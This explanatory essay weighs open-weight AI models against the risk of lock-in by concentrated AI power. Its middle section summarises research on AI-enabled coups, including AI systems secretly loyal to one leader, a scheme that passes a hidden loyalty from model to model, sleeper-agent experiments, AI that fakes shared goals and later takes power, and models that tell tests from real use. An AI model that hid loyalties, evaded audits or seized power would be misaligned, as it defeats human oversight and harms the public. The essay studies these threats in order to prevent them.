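# Open-weight AI models as protection against lock-in by concentrated AI power

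## What are open weights, and what does it mean to keep options open?

Open-weight AI models are models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. A university, company or private person with enough hardware can then run the model without asking its developer. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's computers, and users reach the model only through a service such as a chatbot. RedMonk, a firm of software-industry analysts, counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some fashion (*How to Think About Open Weight Models*, 2026).

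People disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models, but those on both sides say they want society to keep its options open while a powerful and poorly understood technology develops. Supporters of publication fear that a few companies or governments will otherwise decide who may use AI, perhaps permanently. Opponents fear that no one will be able to withdraw a dangerous model once it has been copied. Judging between these views requires some understanding of what a weights file is and what its owner gives up by publishing it.

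### Weights, training and compute

Most present-day AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units loosely modelled on the neurons of a brain. The connections between units vary in strength, and the number that records the strength of each connection is called a weight, or parameter. An algorithm sets the weights during training, when the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake so that the network does better next time.

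The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 expert advisers, describes model development in stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which can make a general model good at reading X-rays or teach it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but fine-tuning alone can be cheap. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples that a stronger model had generated.

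Running a model, or inference, means giving it an input and using the finished weights to compute an output. The chips and data centres needed for training and inference are called compute. Someone who downloads weights skips training, the most expensive stage, but still needs their own or rented compute to use them.

The model is also distinct from the service around it. The American company OpenAI developed both GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a service that offers several models through a chat window and adds web access and filters. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse or fail at harmful tasks. Developers train some of them into the weights and apply others in the service, for instance by blocking a suspicious request before it reaches the model. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards trained into them, and can try to remove those by more fine-tuning.

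### From closed service to open source

There are several arrangements between keeping a model's weights secret and publishing them. For anyone worried about power, the main differences are who can watch how people use the model, who can change it, and who can end access to it.

| Form of release | Who can watch use | Who can change the model | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The developer, whose machines handle every request | The developer; some services let customers fine-tune a version that stays on the developer's machines | The developer, for one user or for all |
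| Gated access for selected users | The developer, as long as the model stays on its machines | The developer, and any recipient who holds the file | The developer, except where a recipient holds the file |
| Open weights | Nobody overall; whoever runs a copy can watch the use of that copy | Anyone, on their own copy | Nobody, for copies that people already hold |
| Open-source AI | Nobody overall, as with open weights | Anyone, with the developer's code and documentation to work from | Nobody, for copies that people already hold |

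Claude 4, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed service. Customers' software sends it requests over the internet, and Anthropic can fix a flaw for every user at once. Gated access limits a model to fewer users. Anthropic kept a later model, Mythos, from the general public because it feared that attackers would use the model to find and exploit software flaws. A developer can also give the weights to approved recipients, but it must then rely on their promise not to share them.

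Publishing the weights ends that dependence on promises because the developer gives up control of the model. Sites where people share models and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers. A motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

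Two kinds of control remain after a model's weights are published. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it relies on courts and good faith and cannot stop the model from running. And if a user rents compute, the owner of the chips can end the rental, and the user then has to move the weights to another provider, if there is one.

Open-source AI requires more than open weights. Under the definition from the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and must have enough of its components to do so. Most downloadable models don't meet this definition. Meta, for instance, published its Llama models with code for running them but not for training them, and under a restrictive licence. BigScience's BLOOM came with weights, data and code, but still carried restrictions on use. Training data and code let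 outsiders examine how a model was made and, with enough compute, rebuild it. They have little effect on who can monitor a model's use or cut off access, so the debate about lock-in is mostly about weights.

A single scale from closed to open is a simplification. In *Untangling AI Openness* (*Wisconsin Law Review*, 2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight components, including compute, data, weights, operational records and labor, and argue that each can be open or closed to a different degree. They add that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their power. A table like the one above therefore describes the legal and technical position of someone who has a model's weights, but how much they can do with them depends on components that nobody has published.

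### A short history

Researchers shared weights before there was much of a market for them. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, were both released with their weights. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, withholding the full model at first for fear of spam and offensive output and publishing its weights nine months later. Meta began its Llama series in 2023 and became the best-known American company to offer weights for download. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's closed model o1 on several standard tests. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open weights since GPT-2. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and which RedMonk considers impractical for users to run on their own machines.

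Developers have also moved away from open weights. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, a year after it had opened GPT-2, and Meta followed Llama with the closed Muse Spark in 2026. Such a change affects only future models. Meta, for example, could not take back the copies of Llama that people already had.

### Option value

Economists have long studied this asymmetry between a step that can be taken later and one that cannot be undone. Option value is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known, instead of committing now. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) formalized the idea, and Claude Henry arrived at it independently in a paper the same year. Economists often call it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on people's dislike of risk.

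The standard illustration is a forest whose owner can preserve it or clear it for farming. The owner can preserve the forest this year and still clear it next year, but clearing it is irreversible. The value of the crops is fairly certain, but the value of the forest is not, since nobody knows what useful species it may contain. Under traditional cost-benefit analysis, the owner picks whichever choice has the higher average value, weighted by probability. The OECD manual *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that this leaves out a third choice, which is to preserve the forest for now and decide once more is known. Preserving it for now has extra value only if the outcome is uncertain, one of the choices is irreversible, and waiting brings information.

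The same reasoning applies to weights. The numbers in this example are invented. A developer must choose when to publish the weights of a finished model. Publishing now would benefit society by 10 units, while publishing a year later would bring only 8, because people would go without the model in the meantime. There is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous capability, which would do society 100 units of harm once the weights are out. A year of study will reveal whether it has that capability.

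- Publish now: 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10.
- Wait a year, then publish only if the model proves safe: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4.

Waiting is worth 16.4 more than publishing at once and 6.4 more than committing never to publish, which is worth 0. The OECD defines option value as the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the better immediate commitment, so the option value here is 6.4.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Let X be the net result of publishing next year, which is 8 if the model is safe and 8 − 100 = −92 if it is dangerous. E stands for the average over the possible cases. The value of being able to choose after the year of study is then

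E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0).

The left-hand term is the developer's average payoff if they learn the facts and then make the best choice. The right-hand term is the best average payoff they can get by choosing before they know the facts. In the example, E[X] is −12, so a developer who didn't know the facts would never publish and would get 0, and the difference is again 6.4. The difference can never be negative, because a developer who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. This is true even if the developer is not risk-averse.

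The case for waiting depends on the numbers. If the chance of danger is p, publishing now is worth 10 − 100p and waiting is worth 8 − 8p, so publishing now is better when p is below about 2.2%. If the chance stays at 20% but the harm is 18 instead of 100, the two options are equally good. The calculation also leaves out any irreversible loss that waiting might cause, such as a rival using the year to make its power permanent.

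Fisher writes that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. If nobody knows more after the year of study, society has merely lost a year's use of the model. The original result assumes that information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, examines the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment reveals anything, and finds that the argument for waiting can then disappear. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

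AI seems to lie between these cases. A developer can test a model privately for a year, which favours waiting. But Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release testing has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. They also report that open release lets more people look for flaws. The invented example, in which a year settles the question, therefore overstates the case for waiting. Limited releases, which give outsiders some access without publishing the file, might supply part of the missing information while giving up less than a full release would.

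### Two ways to lose an option

Environmental economists had already faced the harder problem, in which acting and delaying both permanently rule out some options. The OECD notes that with climate change, money spent on controls cannot be recovered, and warming that happens while governments wait for better science cannot be reversed. Decisions about open weights also involve two possible irreversible losses, one of which is lock-in.

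Lock-in here means a state in which a person, group or system holds power so firmly that society can no longer change course. The software industry uses the word for something milder, customer lock-in, in which a customer depends on one supplier because switching costs too much. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around one company's AI service may find switching expensive, but it can still pay, wait for a competitor or ask a regulator to step in. Under the lock-in discussed here, whoever holds power can block those remedies. Customer lock-in may help a company gain such power, but many customers have been stuck with a supplier that their society could still govern.

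On one view, concentrated control of AI closes options. The developer of a closed model, or a government that can give the developer orders, decides who may use it, for what and until when. As more of the economy and the state comes to run on AI, this control becomes power over everyone who depends on AI, and its holders could use it to keep challengers from ever arising. After the US government's October 2023 executive order on AI, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made a milder version of this argument. It said that open models let more people use and develop AI without relying on a handful of rich companies, and so reduce the likelihood or extent of excessive concentration in the industry. People who fear lock-in go further. For them, the irreversible event is the moment when a few holders of advanced AI can no longer be challenged. They see open weights as a form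 of insurance, because nobody who gains power later can withdraw a file that thousands of people have already copied.

The rival view is that release closes options. A developer can later publish a model it has withheld, but "once opened, a model cannot later be closed or effectively contained," as CSET puts it. If someone then discovers that the model can help build a weapon, or finds a way to bring out that ability by fine-tuning, society can no longer choose to restrict it. This view doesn't require believing that every release is dangerous. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the extra harm a release causes beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, and it may be small for many models. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and still raise the total substantially, and by the time anyone has measured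 the total, all the earlier models are already public.

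## How could a few holders of advanced AI make their power permanent?

Dominant companies have lost their markets to rivals, and dictators have died or lost the support of their armies, so anyone who fears lock-in has to explain why power gained through AI would last. The most detailed explanation is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies very rapid AI progress. The report examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, and considers leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots in place of soldiers. No such AI existed when the report was written in April 2025.

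### Why rulers have needed other people

Someone who stages a coup needs other people's help both to take power and to use it afterwards. In episode 46 of the AI-risk podcast AXRP (August 2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how plotters get that help. Soldiers don't want to fight their own colleagues, so each tries to guess which side the others will join. Plotters capture radio stations and government buildings to make it look as if they have already won. In Davidson's example, a tenth of an army can succeed even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know how many of their colleagues agree with them. Soldiers' expectations of one another also protect established democracies. In the United States, soldiers expect their colleagues to obey the Constitution, so a general who ordered a coup could not count on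 anyone to follow.

People who seize power still have to run the country. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government. Elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their own power, as happened in Venezuela, also need officials and supporters, and must offer them a cause they can believe in.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, Davidson extends this to the history of democracy. He argues that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy to emerge because a country gained an advantage from having an educated and free population. If AI did most of the work, a state could neglect its citizens and still compete with other states. This is a sweeping claim about history, but the argument about coups doesn't depend on it.

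### AI workers loyal to one leader

Davidson and colleagues call an AI system singularly loyal if it serves one person or small group above everyone else. Such systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse an order. In 1973, for example, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A president with a singularly loyal AI workforce would not face such a refusal.

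The AI workforce could be very large. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the biggest AI company will have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion of them, day and night. Nobody knows whether AI will reach that efficiency by 2030.

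Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure, especially in armies and governments, to make AI systems follow the law rather than be loyal to leaders, but they worry that this pressure may fail. In one of their scenarios, a government buys military robots during a crisis. The developer trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, and in the rush nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict. Their behaviour then depends partly on how that training generalises, and the head of state could find that they carry out illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the government bought the robots.

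A plotter might not need to control all of these systems. Davidson says on the podcast that having 10% of them loyal could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### Loyalties that pass from one model to the next

An openly loyal army would alarm people, so Davidson and colleagues also consider loyalties that the developer hides. A secretly loyal system would appear to serve the army or ministry that uses it while working for someone else, as a spy does. They think the head of an AI company would be in the best position to arrange this, in the following way:

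1. The company's AI systems take over most of the work of developing new models, so few employees can see how a model is trained.
2. The head of the company instructs those systems to train the next model to be secretly loyal to him.
3. That model helps to train its successor and gives it the same loyalty, and so on through later generations.
4. Governments and armies buy a later model, or weapons that it designed, without knowing about the loyalty.

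Experiments offer some support for the idea. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. But Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover. Training it into a model also took a lot of technical work, so a company could hardly have done it to a prominent model without anyone noticing.

It is unclear whether detection will keep up. Auditors could test a model on a huge variety of inputs, analyse its internal activity and search its training data for signs of tampering. They would struggle if the company refused to share the data or if their AI tools were much weaker than the company's.

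Davidson also doubts the last step. He told AXRP that an automated military would probably contain hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, not one model in every robot. Contractors would review the designs, and military security staff already look for foreign spies and sabotage. He thinks it might be impossible to design such a complicated force so that one company could secretly control it.

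### Exclusive access to powerful capabilities

A small group could also gain a decisive advantage before any government or army relied on AI, by having much stronger AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues argue that the danger comes when only a few people can use AI that plans strategy, designs weapons and breaks into computers, because rival groups could keep one another in check if everyone had access to it.

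They expect the number of leading developers to shrink, partly because of cost. The cost of developing a leading model was rising about 2.5-fold each year, and they cite a projection that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Governments might also merge companies into one national project for security reasons. The largest gap between developers could open once AI automates AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months of full automation, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years do at recent rates. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, so a company four months ahead of its rivals could have far more capable AI than they do.

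Some trends point away from concentration. Davidson and colleagues count four groups that trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty since. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold each year, so poorer developers can often match a leading model one to two years later. Davidson and colleagues consider this evidence weaker than the reasons for expecting concentration. That judgement relies heavily on automated AI research producing a sudden jump, since without one the gap between leaders and followers might stay about the same.

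Access could narrow inside companies too. Many employees can now use versions of a model with few safeguards because their research requires it. If AI systems did the research, a chief executive could restrict those versions to a handful of people and give their projects more of the company's chips. James Tillman argues in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (November 2026) that extra chips may now matter more. Some recent models keep improving when they get far more compute for a task than they ever had in training. He expects this to make it harder for testers to rule out dangerous capabilities. It also suggests that two people with the same weights could have very unequal capabilities if one had many more chips.

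A milder form of exclusive access already exists. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it chose which organisations could use the model to strengthen their own defences. Whatever its motives, a private company was deciding who would have an important capability. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share such access with several independent parties, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier.

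Exclusive access would also make hidden or open loyalties in AI systems easier to arrange. A head of state could use an AI adviser unavailable to opponents to plan how to get loyal systems into the army, and a chief executive could use superior research tools to hide a system's loyalty from auditors.

Some paths to power would not involve the existing army. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson distinguished a military coup from "self-built hard power", in which a group builds its own forces. Davidson and colleagues also mention a company with an AI monopoly that grows faster than the rest of the economy until it legally owns most of the country's resources. They mention but don't analyse another path, in which someone publishes the weights of a powerful AI system that seizes power by itself and then hands it to the person who released it. Publishing weights could therefore be a way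 to seize power as well as to prevent others from seizing it.

### From seizing power to keeping it

After a coup, a ruler with enough AI workers could ignore strikes and civil disobedience and replace the allies who helped stage it. That would remove the usual threats to a dictator. But the ruler would still grow old, and successors might want something different.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AI could remove this limit as well. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything human minds can do. They claim that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values without loss, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

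A few holders of advanced AI could make their power permanent by staffing institutions with AI systems, which are digital and can be preserved unchanged. Human institutions change as people retire or die and others reinterpret the founding documents. The owner of an AI system can store exact copies of its weights in many places, compare them with the original and replace any that change. An institution staffed by such systems could apply the same judgement for centuries without having to persuade each new generation to accept its founder's aims.

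The argument depends on several conditions:

- **Competence.** AI systems must be able to do all the work the institution needs, including its defence and the maintenance of its machines.
- **Control.** The builders must know how to give the systems the goals they want. Davidson and colleagues point out that if AI systems only pretended to share a coup leader's goals, they might help with the coup and later take power for themselves.
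- **Stability.** The goals must not change as the systems learn. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which new experiences can alter. If AI values are similar, preserving the original file may not be enough, because a system that never learns may be unable to cope with a changing world.
- **No outside challenge.** No one else can be strong enough to intervene. Davidson and colleagues say that a ruler who controlled only one state could face interference from others, unless all of them had agreed to lasting treaties against it.

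The last condition makes lock-in of the whole world much harder to achieve than a coup in one country. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discussed whether dominance in space could provide that kind of power. They considered how the rocket company SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then shut rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking and attacks on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to dominate but not to use it.

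Finnveden and colleagues' claim is about what would be technically feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it. Even a much shorter lock-in would matter, because a regime that nobody could remove for a century would take away the choices of everyone now alive.

### How concentrated is AI today?

Businesses already buy most of their AI from a few suppliers. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan writes that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' AI use through APIs, the interfaces that let a customer's software send requests to a model. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which had signed an open letter in favour of American open-weight models two months earlier.

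The figure comes from an annual report by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) at the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. They surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies, between 7 and 25 November 2025. Respondents estimated how much of their AI work ran on each model. Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by the size of each application, checked them against public financial information, and estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

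The 88% is therefore an estimate of how US businesses divided their spending in late 2025, although Tully and colleagues also call it a share of usage. It leaves out consumers and other countries, and it was about ten months old when Kostanyan cited it. Menlo Ventures (2025) gave the same three companies 77% in a mid-year report, but that figure measured usage without converting it into spending, so the two figures don't show that concentration rose during the year.

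Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives at some of the world's largest companies for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found that OpenAI, rather than Anthropic, led with about 56% of spending. Each firm's survey put a company it had invested in first, since Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and Menlo Ventures in Anthropic. The samples may explain some of the difference, because Wang and colleagues excluded AI coding start-ups, while Tully and colleagues attribute Anthropic's lead largely to coding. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe an "emerging oligopoly", and the same three companies matter most in both surveys.

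The leading position has been less secure than the combined share suggests. Tully and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the companies they surveyed were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier, although they add that switching is becoming more expensive. The market seems to have some customer lock-in and a lot of competition among a few suppliers.

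Tully and colleagues estimate that open models had 11% of the enterprise market, down from 19% a year earlier. RedMonk's figure is much higher, at about half, because RedMonk counts models rather than usage.

These figures don't measure what Davidson and colleagues fear most, a large gap between the best unreleased model and the models available to everyone else. A company could have few customers and still have the strongest AI in its own data centres. Market share is better evidence of how many organisations would be affected if one of the three companies withdrew its service.

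### How likely is a permanent seizure of power?

The first reason for doubt is that Davidson and colleagues' argument requires AI well beyond what existed when they made it, and forecasts of when such AI will arrive differ. They cite company leaders who expected human-level AI within about ten years, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecasts ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition of AGI. Models have improved a great deal since those forecasts. But no government has replaced its soldiers and officials with AI systems, and singular or secret loyalties could enable a coup only after governments had begun to do so.

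Rivals and institutions may also prevent a takeover. Davidson told AXRP that a company leader who wanted more influence might balk at something as flagrant as making an AI secretly loyal to them, and that governments might introduce checks before this became possible. He thinks well-regulated competition between several developers would be safer than a single national project. The outlook is worse in countries such as China and Russia, where he thinks rulers already have much of the power they would need, and AI could make their control permanent without a coup.

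Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that there might be two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40%, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a president could attempt it. He was explaining a personal judgement, since there are no past cases from which to estimate the chances. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power as the second most important problem on its list, but this is limited confirmation because Forethought reports that its own research was one of the main influences on that ranking.

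## How are public weights supposed to prevent this, and who makes the case?

Anyone who wanted to use AI to make their power permanent would need far better systems than their rivals have, and would have to face no outsider strong enough to interfere. Supporters of open weights believe that publishing model weights makes both conditions harder to achieve. Their case combines several mechanisms with different requirements. Some could weaken a would-be dictator, but others would mainly save a company money.

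### A copy that nobody can revoke

Customers of a closed model depend on its developer for continued access. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), 191 countries depend to varying degrees on a few AI providers, and major providers have retired popular models despite protests and restricted access without warning. Sanctions or a change in local law can also make a service unavailable. A hospital that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model in all these cases, even if the developer goes bankrupt.

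This works only if someone copied the file before the cut-off and the hospital has enough compute and staff who know how to run the model. The model must also still be useful. A downloaded copy stays the same unless someone trains it further, while closed models improve.

This protection matters for lock-in because it doesn't depend on the consent of whoever holds power. A ruler could ban a model but would then have to find the copies, including those abroad. The protection covers only people whom a developer could otherwise have cut off. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer of Firefox maker Mozilla, argues that a developer's power to revoke access comes from its contract with its customers, so it has no force over anyone else. He adds that most developers of the strongest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are outside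 the US government's reach anyway.

### The freedom to leave a supplier

An open-weight model can also help people who never download it. In *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (2026), Ramakrishnan, who writes for the AI insurer Armilla, argues that open models can give buyers "a credible right to exit" even if they don't match the best closed models. Being able to leave limits what a supplier can charge and what terms it can impose.

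A small calculation with invented numbers shows when the threat to leave is credible. Suppose a closed service is worth V to a hospital each year and an open-weight model is worth W. Running the open model costs c, and switching to it costs s, spread over the same year. If the closed service charges p, the hospital stays as long as

V − p ≥ W − c − s,

so the most the supplier can charge is V − W + c + s.

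If V is 100, W is 80, c is 30 and s is 10, the supplier can charge up to 60, compared with 100 if the hospital had no alternative. But if the open model is worth only 40 to the hospital, leaving would gain it nothing, and the supplier can charge 100 again. Open weights therefore restrain prices only when the open model is good enough, and cheap enough to run and switch to.

Krikorian thinks suppliers are now making it harder for customers to switch models. The software around a model, often called a harness, controls what the model can access, remember and do. If that software belongs to the supplier, a customer who moves to another model may lose years of stored context. He compares such customers to farmers who bought tractors while the manufacturer kept control of the tractors' software. He advises developers to build on open harnesses, store context in portable formats and keep a second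 model ready.

He also reports a Mozilla estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the revenue. Tully and colleagues' estimate was much lower, but it covered only US enterprises. The low revenue could mean that open models are cheap or that customers with large budgets stay with closed ones, so it doesn't show how much customers' threat to leave holds prices down.

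This mechanism mostly concerns customer lock-in, and a head of state who commands an automated army has no customers to lose. Competition could still matter earlier by taking revenue that a leading company would have spent on its next model, but only 4% of the money goes to open models, so this effect is probably small so far.

### Inspection and change from outside

Users of a closed service can't easily tell whether the developer has changed it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Databricks co-founder Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to degrade some of its model's responses, without notice, to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism from researchers. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to set it.

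Outsiders who have a model's weights can test it without the developer watching, study its internal activity, and fine-tune it to remove behaviour they dislike. This would help against the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear. An army that used a published model could let independent auditors examine the same weights.

But publication exposes only the model the developer chose to publish. A company could release an honest model and sell the army a different one. In most cases, auditors would also lack the training data. Inspection therefore helps prevent lock-in only if outsiders can inspect the systems that hold real power. Otherwise it helps researchers and customers choose better products and catch suppliers that mistreat them.

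### Many developers instead of a few

If a country relies on three AI companies, an outage, a break-in or a bad decision at one of them can affect a large part of the economy. Open weights let many organisations run models on their own machines. Brookings, in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), adds that local models keep working when the connection to a data centre fails, and that sending data away and back takes too long for a rescue drone.

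However, organisations running the same model share its flaws, and they probably all depend on one releaser for the next version. Diversity requires different groups to train different models, which takes compute. Windows on Theory's blog essay *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that the usual way to improve AI is to add more compute, data and power, so AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres, whereas the computers of the 1970s became smaller and more widely distributed.

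Publishing model weights could help prevent lock-in, since it is one way to give rival groups the AI they would need to keep one another in check. This works only if the published models are strong enough to matter against the best unpublished one and the rivals have enough compute to use them. Spreading one model widely makes services more reliable even if it doesn't create such rivals.

### Building without permission

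Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading research only by joining one of a few private companies. He contrasts this with the internet, where Vint Cerf's protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's web let people build new services without asking permission, and whole industries grew on infrastructure that no single company owned. He attributes this openness to decisions by specific people, because telecommunications and computing companies had every incentive to build a closed system.

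States have a similar interest. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, expects the largest models to come from a few American and Chinese companies. It advises other countries not to conclude that they have lost the long-term race, and presents open models as a way for them to take part.

According to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), adopting an open model saves money and staff but doesn't by itself bring knowledge, trust in the model or the ability to replace a dependency. In *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, the Centre for Future Generations observes that Chinese models now dominate open-weight use worldwide, and warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted them uncritically. The new dependency would be milder in one respect, since China could not withdraw files that Europeans already held,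 but it could stop publishing new ones.

This mechanism is the most relevant to global lock-in, because it could give other states enough capability to resist a ruler who controlled one country. For a small firm, building without permission is more often a matter of cost and commercial freedom.

### Statements about political power

The idea that wide access to AI prevents abuse of power predates the market for AI models. When OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, its founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". They also wanted a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

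Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced OpenAI's founding announcement the day it was published. In that version, AI was to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording, but the copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) lacks the word "safely". With that word, the original goal allowed for limits on distribution. The founders also never promised to publish weights. They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents.

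In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in the essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* that publishing weights would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies. He also made a commercial argument, that developers didn't want to be locked into one supplier. He expected governments and large institutions to be able to check criminals who had the same models, because these institutions would have more compute. This responds to fears about misuse, but it weakens his point about power. If compute decides who prevails when everyone has similar models, publishing the weights leaves the owners of the largest data centres in the strongest position. A year later, he said that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*.

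Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has developed the political argument furthest. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he rejected both hostility to technology and uncritical enthusiasm for it. According to Unchained, he complained that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they use it well. His alternative is "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He argues that society should speed up technologies that protect people, especially those that don't need a central authority to run them.

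Buterin doesn't think openness is enough. In January 2025, according to the cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist, he warned that humanity could fall into an "irreversible trap" and called for legal liability and regulation alongside protective technology and openness. He went further at the end of 2025 in his essay *Balance of power*. CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* gives his proposal as "mandate more diffusion", which means making companies share technology. He also favours "adversarial interoperability", in which outsiders build products that plug into a company's system.

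Vitalik Buterin worries that technology lets ever more people cause catastrophes. His answer, d/acc, is to build defensive technology that keeps pace with offence and is open to everyone. The argument depends on defence being able to keep up. If a published model helped attackers faster than anyone could build protection, d/acc would give no reason to publish it.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises another problem, which is that large groups can build everything small groups can, and more. Technology that looks decentralised often combines centralised production with decentralised use. Anyone can own a solar panel, for example, but only a large organisation can manufacture one. Open-weight models fit this description, since thousands of people can use a file that perhaps a few dozen companies could have produced.

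Konwinski accepts part of this objection. He takes the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and doesn't recommend "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, in which scientists from many institutions would share compute, models and staff. He admits that its budget would not match those of the largest AI companies, but hopes that limited resources would push its members towards methods those companies overlook. Unlike publishing finished weights, a commons would help people produce models, so it might add developers as well as users.

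### Statements about markets and accountability

Civil-society groups usually care less about coups than about who controls the companies. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepts that people can abuse open models, but argues that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. In a joint letter in March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

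The AI Now Institute makes a more guarded case that openness is "not a panacea" but can be a cornerstone of efforts to reverse corporate consolidation. In *Openness Made All of This Possible*, the Open Source Initiative argues on purely commercial grounds that a company that thinks its closed model is worth a higher price should persuade customers of this, not ask the government to keep open models out of the US market.

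Brookings argues that if a handful of closed providers dominated American AI, they might capture their regulators, who would then write rules that kept out new competitors. This would be harder to reverse than customer lock-in, because voters and rivals would lose one of the usual remedies. It would still be far from the permanent rule that Davidson and colleagues describe, since a later government could change the regulations.

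### The letter of July 2026

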